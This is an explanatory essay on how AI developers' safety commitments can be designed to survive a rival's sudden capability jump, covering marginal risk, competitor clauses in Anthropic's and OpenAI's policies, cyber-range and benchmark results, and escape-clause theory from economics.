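# Designing AI safety commitments that stay useful after a competitor's sudden advance

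## What is an AI safety commitment, and how can a rival's release make it obsolete?

An AI safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer or government to take or avoid a stated action for safety reasons. Most of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. Anthropic published the first such company policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research group GovAI, reports that by March 2026 eleven other companies had adopted similar documents and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had built on them.

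Developers base their safety commitments on a guess about how fast AI will improve and who will lead. A competitor can prove that guess wrong in a day by releasing a stronger model.

### The basic terms

A safeguard is a measure that makes a model harder to misuse, steal or lose control of. For example, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, offered with different access rules. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that everyone can use Fable, which has protections against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields must apply to use Mythos. Safeguards sometimes fail, and their quality varies considerably between models. When OpenAI tested its models with attempts to trick them into giving forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the attempts and the earlier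 GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

Some commitments always apply, such as Anthropic's promise to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Others, called if-then commitments, take effect only when a stated condition is met. For example, Anthropic promises to keep at least a named set of filters, access limits and security controls in place once a model reaches the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

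The observable condition in such a promise is called its trigger. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which a model can reach by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and writing working attacks on them without human help. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level and had therefore increased testing of its safeguards and security controls.

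A safety roadmap is a published list of dated goals for improving safeguards, security, alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend) and policy. One goal in Anthropic's roadmap is to start "moonshot" security research projects. The company calls its goals ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments.

### One promise, undone four ways

A hypothetical developer, Alder, promises in January not to release any model that can take over a certain test network without human help until Alder has a working filter against cyberattack requests. Its roadmap lists the filter for December because Alder expects its own models to gain that ability at about that time. In March a rival, Birch, releases a model far stronger than anyone had forecast.

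The most obvious damage is commercial. Alder's engineers learn what they can from Birch's release, and by May they have a model that takes over the test network. The promise keeps it off the market until December. A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model. Alder had a lead in February, and each month of waiting now puts it further behind. Customers leave, and perhaps researchers too. Safety may also suffer. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that if a careful developer slows down alone, less careful ones move ahead and it loses its ability to do safety research. Alder's promise would still do what Alder meant it to do, but keeping it would hurt Alder far more than it seemed likely to in January.

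Suppose Alder pays for the filter anyway. The benefit depends on Alder's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what other developers' models already pose. This is R₁ − R₀, where R₁ is the chance of a disaster with Alder's model on sale and R₀ is the chance without it, with every rival's model unchanged. In an invented example, the chance of a crippling attack on a hospital within a year is 1% with no capable model on sale and 5% with only Alder's unfiltered model on sale, so a perfect filter lowers the chance by four percentage points. But Birch is now selling an unfiltered model, which already puts the chance at 5%, and an unfiltered model from Alder would raise it only to 5.5%. The filter now lowers the chance by only half a point, because most of the attackers Alder turns away use Birch's model instead.

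Once both models are on sale, Birch can run the same calculation, taking Alder's model as given, and also arrive at half a point. Both companies can then truthfully report a small marginal risk, although together they have raised the danger by four and a half points. The estimate is also easy to manipulate. Williams and Freund point out that a company allowed to proceed whenever its marginal risk is low has an incentive to argue that it is low, even when it is not.

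Whether a capability is "available elsewhere" depends on the field and can change from month to month. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, then the strongest model at hacking, on 7 April 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found it about equally capable of cyberattacks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But a rival's model may have its own safeguards, so its release does not necessarily make the capability available to everyone. Open-weight models are harder to deal with because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. AISI found that they trailed on cyber tasks by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, though it cautioned that this did not predict whether they would reproduce the more recent jumps. The gap looks much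 wider in research mathematics. In the October results from First Proof (2026), a project that sets AI systems fresh research problems, the best system solved nine problems out of ten, while every answer from the one open-weight system contained major errors. First Proof contrasts these results with a lag of about four months on general benchmarks.

Birch's release also undermines Alder's test. In January, the ability to take over the test network distinguished dangerous models from others. By the summer, Birch's model, Alder's and several cheap ones can all do it, so the test doesn't distinguish those that could break into a well-defended bank from those that couldn't. Alder may end up holding back a minor model that gives no one new abilities, while its commitment has no trigger for the ability that now matters.

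A rival's release can also leave a company too little time to prepare. Every safeguard has a time to build, which is the delay between deciding on it and having it work. Alder set its December date by forecasting its own progress, but Birch's release brought the danger forward to the spring. Even if Alder's directors will bear any loss to keep their word, they cannot have a finished filter ready in May. Holding the model back doesn't make it harmless in the meantime, because staff are using it inside the company and thieves may copy it.

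### How large the jumps have been

A capability jump is an advance in what the best models can do that is much larger or earlier than the recent trend implied. Observers can follow that trend with the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, stops being useful once the best models score near the maximum. Epoch AI explains that the index avoids this problem by combining at least four benchmark results per model, from a pool of more than three dozen. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

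Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On that trend, the record in mid-November 2026 would have been 168, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 in Epoch's newsletter of 11 November, which is at the top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Some of the gap may be an artefact, since Epoch re-estimates its scores as new results come in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November.

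So the autumn records were only somewhat early. The bigger surprise came in 2024, when progress sped up. Models without the reasoning method had improved by about 6 points a year. Extending that trend to November 2026 would have given a score of roughly 146, which is about 28 points too low, or two years of progress at the newer pace. A safety roadmap written in the summer of 2024 could have been wrong by that much even if its reasoning was sound.

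Leads in the same data are short. Thirteen models set a new record between September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average. Google DeepMind twice took the record from OpenAI, and kept it for 16 days in the spring of 2025 and 23 days at the end of that year. About a week after Fable 5.2 was released, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it. Many of these margins are within measurement error, but that would do little to reassure a company in Alder's position, facing seven months off the market.

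A record on the index also doesn't guarantee competence at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models, including the two leaders, on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

Progress in particular skills has been much more abrupt. AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, and directs models to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was weakly defended, and AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon fail to distinguish between the best models. Yellow's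 *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The later version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that had stopped every earlier model, in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had taken it over in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, had failed in every attempt. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute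 had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Still, the test took five months to build, and the models beat it on first use. At the index's average pace, rivals set about three new records in five months.

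GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were only four points apart on Epoch's index, or three to four months of ordinary progress. Yet on Zero Energy, Sol never achieved a full takeover and Astra always did. Part of the contrast comes from the test's all-or-nothing scoring. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used graded challenges on real software and hardware, found a large but less absolute change between the same two models. Success rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, and neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". This matters for anyone writing a trigger, because a modest general advance can carry a model from well short of a threshold to well past it with no warning in between.

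FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, followed a similar course over fourteen months. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote the problems from their own fields, and a computer checks the answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that a problem can take an expert weeks. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5% and that Epoch's website suggested some of the problems might resist AI for decades. That October, GPT-5 Pro reached 13%. In June 2026, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, leaving 43. On the revised set, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

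The first and last figures come from slightly different sets of problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Neither point comes close to explaining a rise from 5% to 97.6%. Harder mathematical questions still remained. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open problems, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. If Alder had tied a promise to Tier 4 in the summer of 2025, the promise would have needed a new trigger within about a year.

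### The dilemma

Alder could write a promise that lapses whenever a rival releases something stronger. Because a new record is set every seven or eight weeks, the promise would soon lapse, and no customer, regulator or competitor could rely on it. Alder could instead promise to keep its commitment whatever anyone else does. The first big jump by a rival would then force it to choose between heavy losses and breaking its word, and it might abandon the promise entirely, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its commitment to pause. An unconditional promise can also distort a company's measurements, because if crossing a threshold would be ruinous, the company has a strong reason not to notice that it has crossed one.

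On balance, Williams and Freund would rather a company be candid about what it will really do than make promises it will not keep. They accept that without the firm promise, releasing a dangerous model would do less damage to a company's reputation. But they had already thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever pause.

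## What do AI companies' policies say they will do if a competitor moves first?

Some AI developers' policies include competitor clauses, which change what the company promises according to what its rivals do. These clauses try to avoid both a promise that lapses at the first surprise and one that ruins the company. OpenAI starts from a strict rule and may loosen it after confirming that a rival has released something dangerous. Since February 2026, Anthropic has started from a looser set of plans and takes on its strictest promises only when it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or are themselves careful. In the weeks after a surprise release, outsiders know little about the rival's safeguards, so OpenAI's strict rule stays in force and Anthropic's strictest promises don't take effect.

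### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's original policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic (2026) recalled when it announced the rewrite that a model that passed a capability threshold needed the next, stricter set of protections. ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk that people with modest resources and expertise might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

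The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes the 2023 commitment underlying its safety levels, which was "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless the company had measures that kept the risk acceptable. An October 2024 revision relaxed many other requirements, including how often Anthropic had to test its models and how precisely it had to name the tests in advance. But the revision kept this commitment, and *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post about the revision, quotes the company reaffirming it.

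Both versions allowed for the actions of rivals. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would have had to consult governments and publicly explain its decision. The condition in a footnote to the 2024 text was much easier to meet. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because the risk Anthropic added would be small. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger, including that from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

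That footnote already addressed Alder's problem. Birch's release could have freed a company with the footnote from its promise, but the company would have had to make a public admission.

### The February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic thinks the old policy partly worked. To meet ASL-3, it had to build better filters for dangerous requests and answers. It switched them on in May 2025, at a cost it considers reasonable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

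Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and Washington had shifted its focus towards competitiveness. Third, the higher safety levels might require measures that no company can take alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

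Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4 of 8 July) contains two lists. One sets out what Anthropic plans to do whatever anyone else does. The other sets out what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it declines to commit to on its own. For example, the policy covers AI that could replace a rare expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. For such a model, Anthropic plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. It recommends that the industry go much further and make a strong argument that even well-funded teams could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to hold back a model that crossed a new threshold until the matching safeguards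 were in place. Now Anthropic must follow the industry list only if its rivals' behaviour activates a competitor clause.

### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Those clauses are in an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". The two that can require a delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as met if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold a year, a ninefold gain overall, so a year at double speed would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

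In the scenario "Anthropic in the lead", Anthropic has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will. It must then produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and must delay development and deployment until it can. The duty ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead, so a rival's capability jump cancels it on the day the jump becomes known. This condition also limits the delay. A company four months ahead can lose at most about four months by keeping the promise, so it is in effect agreeing to use its lead for safety.

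"Competitors have strong safety measures" covers a race among careful companies. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it must match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it does. The word "every" makes this condition hard to satisfy, because the commitment doesn't apply if even one of those companies is careless or secretive. If four rivals each have an independent 80% chance of being demonstrably careful, the chance that all four are is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

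The commitment is weaker in the remaining scenario, "general upleveling", where a competitor has a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but it does not have to delay anything.

If Birch has a highly capable model and poor safeguards, Anthropic is not in the lead under this scheme, and its competitors are not all careful. The appendix might call for Anthropic to try to copy a cheap safeguard from a third company, but it doesn't require a delay. Anthropic would still have to do whatever is on its own list, and it writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April, Anthropic (2026) had added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. But that freedom doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing, so outsiders can't plan around it.

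It is also hard to tell whether the trigger has been met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that it didn't consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have met it. Those statements are compatible, because one concerns a trend and the other a single model. But the policy defines "highly capable" as a property of a model, so it is debatable whether the appendix is now in force. The "in the lead" scenario does cover models that are merely imminent, but it probably doesn't apply, because Anthropic would need clear evidence that nobody else was close. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,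 as saying that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Whether a model has crossed a threshold can depend on a very small margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, figures in the unredacted report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2, and that most of the researchers involved leaned towards "not crossed". A week before 15 July, Anthropic had clarified that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be.

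### When Anthropic justifies a model by pointing at others

Anthropic may also go ahead with a model partly because others already pose the same danger. If it judges that the risk from AI systems like its own is high across the industry, and marginal risk is part of its case for proceeding, it must publish extra analysis in its next risk report. This analysis must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of proceeding, and list what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. This replaces the old footnote's duty to lobby with a weaker duty to report on lobbying.

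Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a risk report. If marginal risk played "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the company's directors, must approve it too. This is a sensible check because it brings in people who don't run the product schedule. Its weak point is that "major" is open to interpretation, and the policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for judgment calls about interpretation. One of the two people who would otherwise make the final decision therefore has a large say in whether the board and the trust must approve the report.

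Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the existing risk. Without such a rule, Alder and Birch could each truthfully report only a small marginal risk. Under Anthropic's rule, Alder would also have to acknowledge the larger danger, but it could still release the model.

### OpenAI's permission to relax

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability. For "Critical" capability, it requires them during development as well. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced an exception that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed,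 publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are adequate, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

The last condition keeps the clause from producing an endless spiral in which each company undercuts the other. Suppose Alder has this clause and Birch doesn't, and their safeguards score 10 and 2. Alder may come down towards 2 but not reach it. If Birch then adopts the same clause, Alder's retreat doesn't allow Birch to weaken its own safeguards, because Alder is still more protective. However, the clause does let the least careful company in the field set the minimum level of safeguards for everyone else.

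The condition about overall risk is less precise, because OpenAI puts no number on "meaningfully". In the hospital example, Alder's unfiltered model raised the chance of a crippling attack from 5% to 5.5%, which a company could call negligible. If five companies in turn each added half a percentage point, the chance would rise from 5% to 7.5% without any of them breaking the rule.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure some dangers against a fixed year, which is a partial remedy, though perhaps not an intended one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to satisfy Californian and European law, measures how much a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses as its baseline a world whose best AI models are those of 2023. Nothing Birch releases will change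 these thresholds. OpenAI's lowest tier for cyberattacks, by contrast, covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", which improve whenever somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model.

The companion document also has a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, and that rule does not mention competitors. Presumably OpenAI could not use the exception in one document to avoid the rule in the other, though it keeps the two documents' definitions separate.

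### Google DeepMind, Meta and the Seoul pledge

Google DeepMind made the industry-wide argument a year before Anthropic, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The framework recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they would do society little good if only one company adopted them. It warned that Google DeepMind's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. This reservation is broader than OpenAI's because it doesn't require the company to confirm anything first and sets no minimum level of safeguards.

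Meta's framework of the same month built the comparison with competitors into its threshold by reserving the most severe category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A company using that test needs no separate clause about competitors, because its model stops meeting the test once a rival's model enables the same scenario. This kind of loosening is the hardest for outsiders to notice because the company doesn't have to announce a change.

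At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and eleven other companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below them. The pledge makes no exception for what rivals might do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can keep the pledge and still define intolerable risk in terms of only the risk it adds to what other companies already pose.

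The clauses with enough detail to compare are Anthropic's, from July 2026, and OpenAI's, from April 2025.

| Clause | Trigger | Evidence needed | Who decides | What may change | What may not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and no competitor soon will | Clear evidence about competitors | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The duty to delay ends with the lead | While the lead lasts, no going ahead without a strong safety argument |
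| Competitors have strong safety measures | All competitors at that level can argue that risk is contained | Strong evidence about every one of them | The same | Anthropic's safeguards rise to match, with delay if needed | Its overall risk reduction may not stay below theirs |
| General upleveling | A competitor has a much better safeguard at similar or lower cost | Strong evidence | The same | Anthropic makes a significant effort to match it | Nothing fixed, and delay is optional |
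| Anthropic's marginal-risk procedure | Industry-wide risk is high and rivals' models help justify proceeding | A comparison with competitors in the risk report | Board and trust as well, if marginal risk plays a major role | Anthropic may proceed despite high absolute risk | It must acknowledge significant absolute risk |
| OpenAI's adjustment | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Required safeguards may fall | They must stay above the rival's, without a meaningful rise in overall risk, and the change must be public |

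### Did Anthropic break its word?

In its defence, the company argues that society faces the combined risk from all developers, so a careful developer that stops alone may only let the others set the pace. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that a pause by one lab would change who leads without bringing about the wider deliberation needed now. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other.

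This argument is persuasive against an indefinite halt by one company. It is much less persuasive against safeguards that cost money but leave the company in the race, and by Anthropic's own account ASL-3 was one of those. A company can also slow down without halting indefinitely. Constantin reports that in November 2026 Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks and paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, while calling for legislation to slow everyone. A short delay that the company can end at will is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause it used to promise, so the episode doesn't refute the argument. It does undercut any version in which slowing down at all would hurt a single company too much.

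The argument also assumes that having a careful company in the lead makes the world safer on balance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he believes this because a leader can push competitors towards better practices by attracting the staff and customers who care about them. But he concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Whether the benefit outweighs the acceleration is an empirical question, and the company judging it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

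Anthropic holds that one lab cannot usefully stop unless it can check that others have stopped, but its conditional promises depend on the same kind of checking. They require clear or strong evidence about what rivals are building and how well they protect it. Anthropic acknowledges in the appendix that in many cases it won't have enough information and will have to use its best judgment. When nobody can verify what rivals are doing, a conditional promise commits a company to very little, while a unilateral one still requires a large sacrifice.

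Williams and Freund accept the rewrite with reservations. They value the new roadmap and risk reports, although both documents still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind's wording from a year earlier suggests that some companies had already done so without that excuse. Still, Anthropic says its first policy encouraged others to follow, so the rewrite could presumably lead them to lower their standards.

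Critics go further and call the rewrite a broken promise. An Anthropic insider, writing in a personal capacity, anticipated this anger in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The insider argued that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but that people had come to think of the policy as more binding than it was.

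The text supports the insider's claim that the warning existed. But the warning described a specific event, in which a rival crosses a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, and Anthropic did not announce in February that this had happened. Instead of invoking that escape clause, it used its general power to amend the policy, which required no such event. It cited blurry thresholds, slow governments and requirements that might prove impossible. It also wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while others pressed on, "has not yet arisen".

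The timing also bothers people, because Anthropic seemed to drop the promise just as it was about to bind. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic disclosed that it found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Crossing that threshold required Anthropic to make a case that it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it published a report of that kind the same day as the disclosure. The requirements it described as possibly unachievable applied to higher levels, which it had not reached. It is therefore fairer to say that Anthropic withdrew the promise before it came due than that it broke it. The difference may be small for anyone who had relied on the promise, such as an employee who joined because of it, since the promise was only going to matter when it became hard to keep.

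Mowshowitz (2026) makes a broader complaint in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He credits Anthropic with making substantial sacrifices to take bold stands, but thinks even the best available developer can fall short of what the situation requires, including one that keeps modest promises perfectly.

Anthropic's announcement discusses only one alternative to the rewrite, defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily comply. Anthropic rightly rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. But it could also have kept the strict rule as the default and tightened its own 2024 footnote, so that it could loosen the rule only with confirmed evidence that a rival was being reckless, and only down to a stated floor. Anthropic would then have stayed bound by the strict rule whenever the evidence about its rivals was unclear, though this would not have solved the problem of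 security requirements that were impossible to meet.

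## When should a developer bind itself, and when should it keep the right to change course?

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up options, as long as the other side can see that they are gone. A house buyer who has bet a third party a large sum that they won't pay more than a certain price is in a stronger position than one who only says they won't. Alder, the hypothetical developer that promised a filter against cyberattack requests, can gain in the same way. Rivals and governments have little reason to rely on the promise if Alder can quietly drop it. But if Alder visibly cannot release a strong model without the filter, a rival may be more willing to build its own filter, and a government can plan around the promise.

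The drawback is that Alder may be bound to something that no longer makes sense. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1970s, mostly for central banks, trade treaties and retirement savings.

### Why a good plan comes apart

A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best when made but its maker no longer wants to follow it when the time comes. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that this can happen even to a well-informed government whose goals never change. In one of the paper's examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never pay for dams and levees, they wouldn't live there. But they know that once the houses exist, protecting them will be sensible, so they build, and the government pays for the levees.

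Call the later policy (levees or none) π₂, the earlier private decision (build or not) x₁, and social welfare S. By the time the government chooses π₂, x₁ is in the past, so a government free to choose looks only at what π₂ does from then on. The best plan made at the start also counts an indirect effect:

(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, directly and through later decisions)

The two choices agree only if this product is zero, which means that people ignore future policy when they decide, or that their decisions don't matter. Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than people expected. A central bank with full discretion, free to do whatever looks best at the time, is therefore tempted to raise inflation above what people expect. People anticipate this, so the country ends up with more inflation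 and no less unemployment.

For Alder, x₁ is whatever others did because they believed the promise. Perhaps a researcher took a job there, or a legislator left cyberattack filters out of a bill. By May they have already acted, so Alder has a reason to drop the promise even if nothing unexpected has happened.

The release of a much stronger model by its rival Birch gives Alder a different kind of reason to change course, because it is new information. A promise worth making in January may not be worth keeping in May, even by the standards Alder held in January. A rigid promise guards against temptation but keeps Alder from responding to new information, while full discretion lets it respond but leaves it open to temptation. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company is responding to new information or giving in to temptation, since a company that only wants the sales will also point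 to its rival.

### Charging for the exit

An escape clause lets a party depart from a promise under stated conditions, usually with a penalty. Flood and Isard (1989), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, considered central banks that don't know how their economy works or how likely each kind of shock is. They favoured combining a simple, verifiable rule with some discretion when time inconsistency is serious and when waiting to learn about a rare shock before reacting would be damaging. AI developers are in much the same position, because nobody has a long record of capability jumps to use in estimating the next one.

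*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) describes a government that appoints a central banker who is more averse to inflation than it is. This lowers average inflation, but the banker responds poorly to shocks to output. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. The penalty is large enough to deter dismissal over an ordinary disagreement but not in an extreme shock, when the banker gives way to avoid being dismissed. An AI company could copy this by putting a cautious safety officer in charge of releases and imposing a penalty on the board if it overrules the officer.

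An invented example shows the effect of the price. Each time Alder breaks its promise, it does 25 units of harm to other people. In 90% of periods, Alder faces ordinary competitive pressure and gains 10 units by breaking the promise. In the other 10%, it faces a real shock and gains 60. The total for everyone is Alder's gain minus the harm to others.

With full discretion, Alder always breaks the promise, and the expected total per period is 0.9 × (10 − 25) + 0.1 × (60 − 25) = −10. If Alder always keeps a rigid promise, the total is 0. If Alder may break the promise by accepting a penalty of 30, it does so only in a real shock. A penalty paid to the people harmed only transfers money, so the expected total is 0.1 × (60 − 25) = +3.5. If the penalty is pure waste, such as months of paperwork, the expected total is 0.1 × (60 − 25 − 30) = +0.5.

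| Price of leaving | When Alder breaks the promise | Total if others receive the price | Total if the price is wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full discretion) | Always | −10 | −10 |
| 5 | Always | −10 | −15 |
| 15 | Only in a real shock | +3.5 | +2 |
| 30 | Only in a real shock | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| 50 | Only in a real shock | +3.5 | −1.5 |
| 70, or no exit | Never | 0 | 0 |

A price below 10 for breaking the promise deters nothing. Any price between 10 and 60 separates real shocks from ordinary pressure, but if the money is wasted, a price above 35 leaves people worse off than a rigid promise would. Real shocks also vary in size. If Alder would gain 28 from breaking the promise after one of them, doing so would cause slightly more good than harm, but a price of 30 would prevent it. When others receive the money, the best price is therefore 25, equal to the harm, because Alder then breaks the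 promise exactly when its gain exceeds the harm.

The example treats all of Alder's gain as a gain to society, which is generous because much of the 60 may be sales taken from Birch. If only 20 of it benefits society, each departure in a real shock loses 5 overall, and the rigid promise is better than one with any exit. People who want firm unilateral promises can therefore accept the arithmetic and dispute only how much of the 60 benefits society.

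### When the price is too high

The table's last row assumes that Alder keeps a rigid promise however much doing so harms it. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) allowed for the possibility that a party might break its promise. In their model, two governments have agreed to keep trade barriers low, and in every period each faces a new and unpredictable amount of pressure from its own industries. Each government can keep the agreement, escape it for one period by accepting a set penalty and then return, or cheat without accepting the penalty, after which the other government never cooperates again.

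A government accepts the penalty for temporarily escaping an agreement when the temptation to escape outweighs it. The agreement survives any shock as long as the penalty is below a certain ceiling. If the penalty is higher, the government would rather leave for good, and the agreement collapses at the first severe shock.

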